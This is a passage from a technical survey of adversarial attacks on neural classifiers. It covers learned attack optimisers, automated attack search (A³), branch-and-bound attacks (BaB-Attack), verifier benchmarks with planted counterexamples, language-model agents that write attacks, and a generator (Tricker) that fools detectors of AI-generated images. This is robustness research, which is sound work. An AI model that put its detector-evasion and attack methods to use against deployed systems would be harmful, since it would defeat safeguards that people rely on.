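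∇ₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current point, hₜ is the hidden state and gₜ is the direction of the step. R takes the gradient and hidden state of one input value at a time and outputs a number between −1 and 1, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Each input value has its own hidden state, but all share the same roughly 5,000 parameters. The rule can therefore be applied to images of any size and target models of any design.

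A toy update rule with one hidden number, h, shows the effect of memory. At each step, the rule replaces h with tanh(g + 0.5h), where g is the new gradient and 0.5 is an example of a weight that training would set. It then takes a step of tanh(h). If h starts at 0, gradients of 1, 1 and −1 produce steps of 0.64, 0.71 and −0.47. The step grows while the gradient keeps its direction and shrinks when it reverses, whereas PGD would take three steps of equal size.

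Yang and colleagues train R by unrolling the attack. They run it for 20 steps, add up the target's loss over all of them, and use the gradient of this total to adjust R's parameters so that the total increases. Each position depends on every earlier output, so computing the full gradient would mean going back through the whole run. They use a truncated version that goes back only a limited number of steps.

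The projection Π interferes with this training. If a step takes an input value past the edge of the budget, Π returns it to the edge, and a slightly different step would end in the same place. The derivative is then zero, so the step contributes nothing to training. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the projection when they calculate derivatives, but still apply it when they attack. They also subtract 0.1 · ‖gₜ − sign(∇ₜ)‖² from the objective at each step, which keeps R close to PGD unless a departure raises the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. Without this penalty, training was slower and the resulting attack was weaker.

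An update rule that works on the networks it was trained on may fail on others. To address this, Yang and colleagues train with four defended networks and hold one out in each round. They make a trial update to the rule's parameters using three of the networks, test the updated rule on the fourth, and then change the parameters in a way that helps on all four. The full method is called MAMA.

### A small gain over hand-designed attacks

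Yang and colleagues tested MAMA on 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, four of which they had used to train it. Each attack on an image had 20 starts of 100 steps. The starts came from a hand-designed method called ODI, which first moves the image so as to change the network's scores in a random direction. The table gives robust accuracy on four of the networks, with TRADES the only one that MAMA had trained on:

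| Network | PGD, margin loss | PGD with ODI starts | AutoAttack | MAMA with ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.95% | 53.09% | 53.09% | 53.02% |
| Pre-Training | 56.36% | 54.96% | 54.94% | 54.81% |
| LS | 54.44% | 52.72% | 53.00% | 52.60% |
| FastAT | 45.88% | 43.50% | 43.41% | 43.32% |

MAMA lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 12 networks, by 0.03 to 0.40 percentage points, and used about 2,000 forward passes per image compared with AutoAttack's 7,400. Most of its improvement over ordinary PGD came from its ODI starting points, which lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.33 points. The learned rule lowered it by a further 0.12 points, or about 12 images in 10,000. ODI without the learned rule needs the same number of passes as MAMA and runs slightly faster, so the learned rule does not account for the speed advantage over AutoAttack.

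In a simpler test with 20 steps, a rule trained separately for each network beat PGD by 0.14 to 0.16 points. These gains are tiny but probably not due to chance, since repeated runs differed by only about 0.01 points. They mostly disappeared on new networks. Robust accuracy on Pre-Training was 56.74% under MAMA and 56.77% under PGD, and on FastAT it was 46.69% under both. Rules trained without the held-out network did slightly worse than PGD on Pre-Training.

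Generalising to new images was less of a problem. Yang and colleagues trained some rules on the same 10,000 test images that they used for evaluation, which would normally make the results suspect, but rules trained on only 1,000 of these images did about as well. A MAMA rule trained on CIFAR-10 also transferred to ImageNet without further training, beating AutoAttack by 0.05 points on one network and tying with it on the other.

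These tests used the same perturbation budget for every image, so they don't show how well the rule would work on Jaeckle and Kumar's cases, where the budget is barely large enough for PGD to succeed.

### Learned attackers inside adversarial training

Adversarial training has to attack every training image again and again while the target changes. This makes speed valuable, and it also gives a learned attacker a constant supply of similar problems. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, trained an attacker and a classifier together and varied what the attacker could read. One version saw only the image, like the one-pass generators. Another also saw the target's gradient at the original image, and a third used the gradient twice, before and after a first change. The CIFAR-10 results were:

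| Attacker used in training | Seconds per pass through the data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Learned, image only | 294 | 94.5% | 0.01% |
| Learned, one gradient | 618 | 85.8% | 51.2% |
| Learned, two gradients | 805 | 85.4% | 54.3% |

Training against the fastest attacker produced a classifier with no real robustness, much as training on FGSM did for Mądry and colleagues. The classifier had learned to resist only that generator's perturbations. Using a single gradient prevented this, and training still took less than half as long as with PGD.

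The networks trained with attackers that were given gradients held up fairly well against longer attacks, with accuracy falling to 47.7% and 52.1% under 100 steps of PGD. The 47.0% for PGD training comes from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so differences in the training set-up may explain part of the improvement. CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, gives a better comparison because Jiang and colleagues trained the baseline themselves. Under 100 steps, accuracy was 22.1% with PGD training, 26.7% when the attacker was given one gradient and 29.8% when it was given two.

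Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, used a recurrent rule similar to MAMA's but with only 120 parameters. They trained it alongside the classifier for ten steps per image and gave step t a weight of t in the training loss, so the last step counted ten times as much as the first. AdvGNN does the opposite and emphasises early progress.

This learned rule was an efficient attack. Against a PGD-trained network, ten learned steps left 41.07% accuracy, compared with 42.32% for ten PGD steps. Forty learned steps left 40.70%, about the same as 100 PGD steps. Classifiers trained with the rule were also more robust. Across two network designs and two training methods, their lowest accuracy under any of the tested attacks was 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with the usual training.

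However, this training was slower, taking 269 seconds per pass through the data instead of 122. The learned rule needs as many gradients as ten-step PGD, and training it adds computation. Xiong and Hsieh did not test whether spending the extra time on PGD with twice as many steps would have worked equally well.

Neither group tested its classifiers with AutoAttack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used it to test more than 50 networks and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by over ten points. A stronger attack could erase Xiong and Hsieh's small gains. One network that Jiang and colleagues trained with a different method may have masked gradients, because its accuracy looks too high. They report 73.5% accuracy under 100 steps of a Carlini–Wagner attack at a budget of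 0.031, while none of the 12 networks Yang and colleagues tested kept much more than 60% under AutoAttack.

### GENADA: applying a generator repeatedly

An attacker can also take several steps without consulting the target at all. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attack classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a household's power use over a day. Their generator G reads a series x and outputs a perturbation of ε · sign(G(x)). The iterated version divides the budget among T steps:

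xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(G(xₜ)) )

G receives the altered series as input at each step, but not the target's loss or gradient. Unlike SPARK, whose loop mainly supplies a starting point, GENADA returns the final series.

Training uses the target's gradients. To save memory, Baronov and colleagues calculate them only for the last three steps of each run. They begin with three-step runs and add a step in each round of training until the runs reach T steps, usually 5 or 15.

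They tested three datasets and three target designs: LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a network of filters). Each cell gives the fooling rate in one step, followed by the rate for the iterated version:

| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 18.5%, 67.4% | 66.1%, 57.2% | 45.6%, 74.4% |
| GunPoint | 71.3%, 77.3% | 77.3%, 90.7% | 87.3%, 77.3% |
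| Strawberry | 78.9%, 75.7% | 95.1%, 90.0% | 97.3%, 53.0% |

Iteration helped in four cases and hurt in five. The step size of ε/T may explain why it hurt, and Jaeckle and Kumar also blamed this step size for the failure of the original MI-FGSM. A single step always changes every value by the full ε, but T smaller steps add up to ε only if they all go in the same direction. Baronov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

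Iterative FGSM, a gradient attack, had an average fooling rate of 79.9% over the nine cases when run for ten steps, compared with 70.8% for one-step GENADA and 73.7% for iterated GENADA. These averages favour GENADA because each of its figures is the best result from several generator designs. Both versions of GENADA produced perturbations faster than the gradient attacks.

The LSTM trained on PowerCons is an exception. Ten-step iterative FGSM fooled it on only 11.3% of series, compared with 36.1% for a single FGSM step and 67.4% for iterated GENADA. Amos had suggested that a model trained on many problems might get past points where separate gradient searches fail, and this could be an example. A gradient attack with random restarts would be a better test, because iterative FGSM clearly did badly on this network.

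### What feedback can correct

GENADA can correct an early mistake only if G has learned to recognise it from the altered series. MAMA and the rule of Xiong and Hsieh receive a new gradient at each step, which reflects the target's response. This feedback removes one of the four causes of failure in one-pass generators, the lack of a check at attack time. It also reduces the effect of limited capacity, because the rule only has to find one good step at a time.

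The other two causes remain. Training still optimises an average over many problems, and unfamiliar networks still cause difficulty, as Yang and colleagues' 20-step tests show.

Gradients also describe only the current point. In the earlier example with two brightness values, PGD gets stuck if it starts from the original image, and so would a recurrent rule that handles each value separately. Both values have the same gradient, the same empty hidden state and the same parameters, so they always move by the same amount. As long as they stay equal, the margin cannot fall below 4.999, although it is −1.4 at (8, −8). A random start would separate them.

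Random starts help less when a defence makes the gradient zero everywhere. Xiong and Hsieh removed the constant terms from their rule so that it would settle near a maximum of the loss. As a result, if the gradient is zero at every step, the hidden state stays at zero and the attack never moves. Attacking such a defence requires a different kind of method.

### Assembling an attack for each defence

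Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences with attacks that they had adapted to each one. They concluded that automation cannot replace this careful tuning. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of it. Their tool, A³, combines three kinds of component:

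- an attack algorithm and its settings, chosen from eight algorithms including PGD, APGD, Carlini–Wagner and Square Attack
- a loss function
- a change to the network that makes it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or replacing its gradient with that of a smoother function.

A³ uses the changed network only to build perturbations, then tests them on the original. It first picks the network change that works best with APGD. Next it tries 64 attacks on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps four, then tests the four on 400 images to choose one. This takes 11,200 single-image attacks, whereas running all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600. A³ then repeats the search on the images it hasn't yet broken, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

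A³ uses the chosen sequence for all images on one network, but starts its search from scratch for the next network. Yao and colleagues suggest learning across networks as future work.

A³ was compared with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On five leading adversarially trained networks, the robust accuracies measured with the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points. The attacks that A³ found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but A³ took longer in total on all five networks because of its search time. On one network, AutoAttack took 818 minutes, while A³ took 761 minutes to find its attack and 226 to run it.

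A³ was much more useful against unusual defences. One network with a detector that rejected suspicious inputs had a robust accuracy of 77.6% under AutoAttack, 39.5% under three attacks chosen by A³ and 26.9% under eight. The defence's designers had reached 31.6% with hand-made attacks. In another network, a distorting layer had raised accuracy under AutoAttack from about 5% to 15%. A³ removed the layer while building its perturbations, and accuracy returned to about 5%.

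Because A³ scores each candidate attack by whether it fools the original network, it can discard one that fails on masked gradients and switch to another. It still needs a suitable component and enough time. One defence that obscures gradients kept 63.6% accuracy under the normal time limit, but only 17.7% when each attack could run for 30 seconds per image.

### Language models that write attacks

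A language model can write new attack code instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach to attack classifiers that keep learning new classes from a few examples. Attacks written in one attempt did poorly. Results improved when the language model could repeatedly revise its code after seeing how the attack performed on the target.

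*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents on 75 implementations of image defences. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and has to produce adversarial examples against it. Of the implementations, 24 are exercises from a course, with clean, simple code, and 51 come from research projects. In the conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%, so the newer model's advantage was mainly on research code.

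Some of these defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. To see how much this could help, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the relevant attack paper. The agents' success rate did not improve significantly, so knowing how to break a defence was not enough for these 2025 models to write a working attack on it.

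## Searching inside the network: BaB-Attack and deliberately hidden counterexamples

Jaeckle and Kumar objected that optimisation attacks ignore the structure of the target network. AdvGNN learns to use that structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it with a fixed procedure, BaB-Attack, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. BaB-Attack searches over the states of the neurons inside the network instead of over pixel values.

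### From pixels to switches

A hidden neuron in a ReLU network is on when it passes its value through and off when it outputs zero. Once an attacker fixes the state of every neuron, the network and the margin both become linear. Finding the lowest margin is then a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. If the lowest margin is negative, the input that produces it is an adversarial example.

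A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible on/off patterns, and each pattern that a permitted input can produce corresponds to one linear piece of the network. Judging by their layer sizes, three of the networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked each have 6,244 hidden neurons, as many as Jaeckle and Kumar's Wide network. For a network of that size, the number of possible patterns has 1,880 digits. Many neurons cannot switch within the budget, which rules out most of these patterns, but far too many remain to check one by one.

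The region search of Croce, Rauber and Hein also solved the problem on one linear piece of the network at a time, but it gave no information about the pieces it didn't visit. BaB-Attack adds a way to rule out many pieces at once.

### Bounds on whole regions

Suppose a neuron's value z lies between l and u for every permitted input, with l negative and u positive. Let y be its output and s its switch, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. Four conditions describe the neuron exactly:

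y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us and y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second requires z to be zero or negative. When s is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. An attack on the whole network is therefore a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle such problems, but they are slow on networks.

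Letting s also take values between 0 and 1 gives the relaxed problem that AdvGNN uses for its hints. This problem is much easier to solve, and its lowest margin is a lower bound on the true lowest margin.

BaB-Attack is named after branch and bound, a method that fixes a few switches, relaxes the rest and computes this lower bound. If the bound is positive, the region contains no adversarial example, however many linear pieces it has. If the bound is negative, the region may contain one, so the search fixes another switch and computes the bound again. Zhang and colleagues compute the bounds with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that handles thousands of regions in parallel on a graphics processor.

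### A tree with two neurons

Take a network with one input and a budget of 8 levels, so the change δ lies between −8 and 8. It has two hidden neurons with values z₁ = δ + 4 and z₂ = δ − 2, and its margin is

m = 1 + relu(z₁) − 3 · relu(z₂).

The margin is 5 at the original input. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to δ = −2 and then to −4, where the margin is 1. Beyond that point both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so PGD makes no further progress. The adversarial examples lie in the opposite direction, above δ = 5.5.

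Branch and bound starts with the ranges of the two neurons, which are −4 to 12 and −10 to 6. With both switches relaxed, the lower bound on the margin is −5, so an adversarial example is possible. The search then splits on neuron 1:

- Neuron 1 off: δ is at most −4. With neuron 2 still relaxed, the bound is −3.5.
- Neuron 1 on: δ is at least −4, and the bound is −5.

Neither bound is positive, so the search can't discard either branch yet. It tries the one with the lower bound first and splits on neuron 2:

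- Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off: δ is between −4 and 2, and the lowest margin is 1. This region contains no adversarial example.
- Both neurons on: δ is between 2 and 8, and the margin is 11 − 2δ. Its lowest value is −5, at δ = 8, which is an adversarial example.

The bound of −3.5 for the other branch was misleading, because the true lowest margin there is 1. A relaxation that is too loose can send the search into a region with no counterexamples. The order of the splits also matters. If the search had split on neuron 2 first, it would have found a positive bound of 1 for the "off" branch and discarded half the tree immediately.

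A random start above δ = 2 would also have led PGD to the counterexample. More than a third of the starts in this example are above 2, but restarts are less reliable with thousands of inputs.

### Reaching the bottom of the tree

A verifier has to examine every region, so it usually works on the region with the worst bound and builds a wide, shallow tree. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, but the search gives an exact answer only once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. BaB-Attack therefore tries to get deep into the tree quickly, in three ways.

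The first is beam search, which keeps a limited number of regions at each stage and drops the rest. BaB-Attack fixes eight switches at a time, which divides each region into 256. It discards the regions with positive bounds and samples from the others with probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1 × bound). This favours lower bounds only slightly when the bounds are close together. In the example, a search that kept one region would choose the correct branch 54% of the time and the empty one 46% of the time. But a region with a bound of −30 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a bound of −10.

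BaB-Attack needs to fix only some of the switches this way, because it passes promising regions to a general-purpose integer solver, which then has a much smaller problem to solve.

The second way, called diving, uses near-misses, which are inputs with a small but still positive margin. BaB-Attack collects these from PGD runs and adds better ones as the search continues. If a neuron has the same state in all the near-misses, diving assumes that an adversarial example probably has that state too, and fixes it without trying the alternative. This makes the solver's problem smaller, but the assumption may be wrong.

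The third way is local search. It takes one near-miss, keeps most of its on/off pattern and frees the neurons on which the near-misses disagree. The solver then finds the best combination of states for the freed neurons. (Zhang and colleagues give the threshold for disagreement as zero, which would free every neuron if taken literally. They presumably freed a neuron as soon as one near-miss differed from the others.)

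The stuck PGD run shows why this can work. At δ = −4, neuron 2 is off and neuron 1 counts as on because its value is exactly zero. If the solver keeps neuron 1 on but can switch neuron 2, it moves straight to δ = 8, past the hill in the margin that stopped PGD. Zhang and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from the near-misses, but this didn't help because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

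With backtracking and unlimited time, this kind of search would either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. BaB-Attack gives up that guarantee to run faster, so its failure on an image does not show that the network is robust there.

### Images that neither attacks nor proofs had settled

Zhang and colleagues tested each of eight networks on all 10,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They first ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, followed by AutoAttack. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images that survived. They call an image a hard instance if none of these attacks could break it and the verifier could not prove it safe.

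Two of the eight networks had been trained to make proofs easy, and between them they had just one hard instance. The other six had 3,200. Zhang and colleagues gave BaB-Attack and a general-purpose integer solver up to an hour on each:

| Network | Budget | Hard instances | BaB-Attack | Integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (digits) | 0.3 | 47 | 20, in 36 s | 20, in 66 s |
| B (digits) | 0.3 | 616 | 32, in 167 s | 20, in 2,210 s |
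| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 151 | 3, in 55 s | 3, in 989 s |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 265 | 1, in 96 s | 1, in 867 s |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 914 | 6, in 108 s | 3, in 1,852 s |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,207 | 26, in 66 s | 9, in 938 s |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 images, or 2.75%, and the integer solver broke 56. The times are averages over solved cases only, so they exclude the time spent on the other 97% of images. On every network except A, BaB-Attack was at least nine times as fast as the solver when it succeeded, but it had the advantage of a GPU, while the solver ran only on CPU cores. Both attacks work within a fixed ℓ∞ budget and do not look for a smaller perturbation.

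Network A accounted for 20 of the 88 successes, although it had only 47 of the hard instances. On the other five networks, the success rate was about 2.2%.

Six other attacks did much worse. Square Attack, with more queries and restarts than usual, broke seven images. An enlarged version of AutoAttack broke two, as did an attack that models the distribution of adversarial inputs. FAB, MI-FGSM and a variant of MI-FGSM that randomly transforms the image broke none. However, MI-FGSM ran for only 20 steps and took about 0.02 seconds per image. Jaeckle and Kumar found that larger steps and restarts greatly improved this attack, so its failure here is only weak evidence against using momentum.

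### Which parts of the search mattered

Zhang and colleagues also switched parts of BaB-Attack on and off for the two digit networks:

| Version | Network A, of 20 | Network B, of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with local search | 20 | 31 |
| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

The test on network A covers only 20 of its 47 hard instances, the same number that the full attack solved. If they are the same 20, the full attack was guaranteed a perfect score.

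Network B is more informative. Local search raised the number of successes from 6 to 31, and diving added only one more, so most of BaB-Attack's success on this network depended on near-misses that PGD had supplied at the start. BaB-Attack is better described as a continuation of a gradient attack than as a replacement for one. The experiment did not test local search without beam search, so it doesn't show whether those 31 successes required the bounds.

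### How much the standard attacks had missed

Across the six networks, the standard attacks broke 13,430 images and the verifier proved 29,965 safe. BaB-Attack broke 88 more, so at least 13,518 images have adversarial examples. If all the remaining hard instances have them too, the total is 16,630. The standard attacks therefore broke between 81% and 99.3% of the vulnerable images.

The range is similarly wide for individual networks. On network B, proofs put robust accuracy at 67.46% or higher, while 73.62% of images withstood the standard attacks. BaB-Attack lowered the upper figure to 73.30%. On network F, which had ordinary training, it lowered the upper figure from 21.07% to 20.81%, while proofs cover only 9.00% of images. BaB-Attack confirmed that standard attacks overestimate robustness on these networks. The error it showed was only about 0.3 percentage points, but the true error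 could be much larger.

The success rate of 2.75% is also hard to interpret because we don't know how many of the hard instances have adversarial examples. It could be anything from a perfect result, if only 88 do, to a poor one, if they all do. Jaeckle and Kumar's test set avoids this uncertainty because they chose budgets at which a very long PGD search had succeeded.

### Choosing cases that one attack has failed

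Zhang and colleagues selected images that PGD and AutoAttack had failed to break, so both attacks necessarily score zero on them at the settings used for the selection. This would be true even if BaB-Attack were no better overall. Suppose two attacks each break 90% of 1,000 vulnerable images, and their failures are independent. The first misses about 100 images, and the second breaks about 90 of those, so on these 100 images the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. Selecting the images that the second attack misses would reverse the scores.

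The comparison with the integer solver is fairer because neither it nor BaB-Attack was used to select the images. The comparison with PGD shows that a very large gradient search can miss some adversarial examples, since each of the two PGD attacks took 500,000 steps over its restarts. But it doesn't show that BaB-Attack works better on an ordinary set of images, because Zhang and colleagues did not run it on the 13,430 images that the standard attacks had already broken. They recommend using it only after faster attacks have failed.

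The verifier also affects the selection. A stronger verifier would prove more images safe, so fewer hard instances would remain and a larger share of them would have adversarial examples. BaB-Attack's success rate would then rise without any change to the attack.

### Planting adversarial examples that PGD can't find

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks with deliberately planted counterexamples. In verification, a counterexample is an input that violates the property being checked, here an adversarial example. When no one can find a counterexample, it is hard to check a verifier's claim to have proved a network safe. Planting one removes the doubt, because any such claim must then be wrong.

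Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and perturbation budgets of 0.2 or 0.5. They used random inputs with values between −1 and 1 and random labels. For each network, they chose ten inputs and gave each a random perturbation that changed every value by at least 98% of the budget. They then trained the network to misclassify these ten altered inputs but correctly classify any other perturbed inputs that PGD could find.

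Two details of the training made this possible. First, training stopped pushing an altered input toward the wrong class once that class led by 0.01. Across four test settings, this limit produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten. Without it, the average was 0 to 1.2, because attacks found the more confident mistakes more easily. Second, training used the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, not just the latest one. Using only the latest produced no hidden counterexamples in any of the four settings.

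After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept only the 206 of the 260 cases in which neither attack found a counterexample.

They also measured how far the planted counterexamples were from the decision boundary, the nearest point at which the network gives the correct answer. On the two networks they analysed, the average ℓ∞ distances were 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴. In an ordinary image file, the smaller distance is about a thirtieth of one brightness level.

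The first of these networks has 25 inputs and a budget of 0.5. A cube that reaches 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ in every direction from a planted point fills about one part in 10⁸² of the permitted region. The real adversarial region may be larger, because the measured distance is only to its nearest edge. The linear examples showed that small volume alone doesn't defeat a gradient attack, but this network was also trained against PGD, so the gradients around the planted point probably lead away from it. These counterexamples therefore combine two of the difficulties described earlier, a narrow target and unhelpful gradients.

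The hidden counterexamples are also artificial, because Zhou and colleagues designed them to evade PGD. They are evidence that PGD can miss adversarial examples in a network, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces such cases.

### Verifiers on the planted cases

Zhou and colleagues gave several verifiers 100 seconds per case, and the verifiers missed most of the counterexamples. None found any of the 20 in vision transformers or the 18 in networks with tanh units, which are smooth instead of piecewise linear. When it split on neurons, α,β-CROWN found between 0% and 17.5% of the counterexamples, depending on the network design.

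The highest reported figure is 65%, for networks with sigmoid units when α,β-CROWN divided up the input region instead of the neurons. This is an average over two networks, one with a single hidden counterexample and the other with ten. To average 65%, the tool must have found the single counterexample in the first network and three of the ten in the second, or four of the 11 overall.

Three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, wrongly declared some of the networks safe. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and another tool, NeuralSAT, to a shared library that mishandled certain layers that average neighbouring values, a bug the library's developers have since fixed. BaB-Attack's test networks have no such layers, so this bug should not have affected the selection of hard instances. In general, though, a false proof would remove a vulnerable image from a set of hard instances without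 anyone noticing.

### What the competitions found

In 2025, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) adopted a version of SoundnessBench with 50 cases, all of which had counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly declared 12 cases safe, while a third tool, CORA, found none and wrongly declared 18 safe.

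The perfect score shows that a verifier can find counterexamples built to evade PGD. However, the α,β-CROWN team proposed this set of cases, and the competition lets teams choose their own settings. According to Zhang and colleagues' conference slides, BaB-Attack has been part of α,β-CROWN since 2022, but Kaulen and colleagues do not state which part of the tool found the counterexamples.

The organisers scored the results twice. When they required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on their own machines, they penalised none of the 30 false claims of safety. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they penalised all 30. This suggests that some of the counterexamples were so close to the boundary that rounding errors decided whether they counted. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same input can violate a property on one type of hardware but not on another.

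Another set of cases in the 2025 competition resembles Zhang and colleagues' hard instances. It contained 200 cases on two vision transformers, and its designers had removed any case where PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. No verifier found a counterexample in any of them. The leading tool, again α,β-CROWN, proved 125 safe and left 75 undecided after 100 seconds each.

In 2026 the organisers added a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which uses only PGD to look for counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of the competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 and entered 24 sets of cases, compared with SuperSimple's 17. On the largest set, which concerned sentence classification, both tools found 662. On networks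 for avoiding aircraft collisions, SuperSimple found 38 and α,β-CROWN found 47. A basic gradient attack could therefore find most of the counterexamples in the competition.

Undecided cases are still common on larger networks. For one new set of cases, the designers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems, using six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. It timed out on 2,994 problems (about 5%), including 14% of those for one network. They then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the competition. On these, α,β-CROWN proved 27 safe, found 11 counterexamples and left 22 undecided. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, so the extra search did not increase the number.

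None of these experiments included a learned attacker, so they don't show whether learning would help on instances where PGD fails. AdvGNN would be a natural candidate for networks C, D and E, which appear to have the same layout as one it has already attacked. It would first need training examples that PGD misses, and a set built from PGD's successes, like the one Jaeckle and Kumar used, contains none. BaB-Attack's 88 adversarial examples could supply some, but only ten come from those three networks.

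## Tricker: when a generator's training cost pays for itself

BaB-Attack can spend an hour on one image. Tricker, the one-pass generator of Awad and colleagues, takes about 13 milliseconds per image, but it first needs between 47 minutes and more than three hours of training. Whether the training is worth the time depends on how many images there are to attack and how long the alternatives take.

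Awad and colleagues tested the robustness of four detectors of AI-generated pictures (D³, GramNet, RINE and SPAI) on pictures from five image models, including BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They measured recall, the share of AI-generated pictures that a detector recognises, so a lower recall means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the detectors averaged 90.36% recall.

### The network and its loss

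Tricker has about 8 million parameters. It compresses a 256 × 256 picture and rebuilds it in altered form, while direct connections carry fine detail past the compressed stage. Awad and colleagues trained a separate Tricker for each pairing of a detector and an image model, using 4,000 pictures and this loss:

−2 log p + 5 · RMSE

Here p is the probability the detector assigns to the altered picture being real. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of colour values.

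When p is 0.5, the first term is 1.39, and a perturbation with an RMSE of 5.74 levels out of 255, Tricker's average, adds 0.11. Once p reaches 0.99, the first term falls to 0.02, and most of the remaining loss comes from the size of the perturbation. Like the loss for Baluja and Fischer's ATNs, this one penalises larger perturbations but sets no limit on their size. In a test on RINE, a low penalty gave a success rate of nearly 99% by the third epoch (pass through the training pictures), while a higher penalty kept it to about 82%.

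### Two attacks that search each image

Awad and colleagues compared Tricker with two optimisation attacks, MIG and MuMoDIG. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MIG, which replaces the ordinary gradient with an integrated gradient. The attack averages the gradients at points along a straight line from a black image to the current one, then multiplies each average by the corresponding pixel value.

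Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as one pixel value increases from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. At a pixel value of 0.8, the ordinary gradient is zero. The average gradient between 0 and 0.8 is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the integrated gradient is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the attack still has a direction to follow. Ma and colleagues chose integrated gradients because these are more similar across networks than ordinary gradients are, which should help perturbations transfer.

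The rest of MIG works like MI-FGSM, with momentum and signed steps of size ε/T. The original version takes 25 steps with 20 points on each line, so it needs 500 gradients per image. MuMoDIG replaces the single line with several more varied paths. Awad and colleagues ran both attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and otherwise kept a software library's default settings.

### The break-even point

Tricker's training pays for itself once the time saved on individual images adds up to the training time. The number of images required is

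N = training time / (t_A − t_T), rounded up,

where t_A is the other attack's time per image and t_T is Tricker's. Against D³, training took 292 seconds per epoch for an average of 32.8 epochs, or about 9,578 seconds. MIG took 15.78 seconds per image and Tricker 0.013, so each image saved 15.77 seconds and the break-even point was 608 images. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Detector | Training time | MIG: time per image, break-even | MuMoDIG: time per image, break-even |
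|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 2.7 hours | 15.78 s, 608 images | 5.55 s, 1,730 images |
| GramNet | 47 minutes | 0.37 s, 7,956 images | 0.49 s, 5,954 images |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 s, 1,296 images | 2.16 s, 4,693 images |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 s, 1,322 images | 2.35 s, 4,998 images |

The main white-box test had 2,000 pictures for each of the 20 pairings of a detector and an image model. At the average times in the table, attacking all 40,000 would take MIG about 91 hours and MuMoDIG about 29. Tricker would need about 48 hours, nearly all of it for the 20 training runs. It would therefore be faster than MIG, but faster than MuMoDIG only on D³.

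### Why cheap gradients favour optimisation

Training was quickest on GramNet, yet Tricker took longest to pay off there. Each training picture requires one gradient through the detector, at a cost c, plus Tricker's own computation, at a cost g. An optimisation attack requires k gradients per image and little else. If training processes M pictures, counting repeats, and Tricker's time per new image is negligible, the break-even point is roughly

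M(g + c) / kc = (M/k)(1 + g/c).

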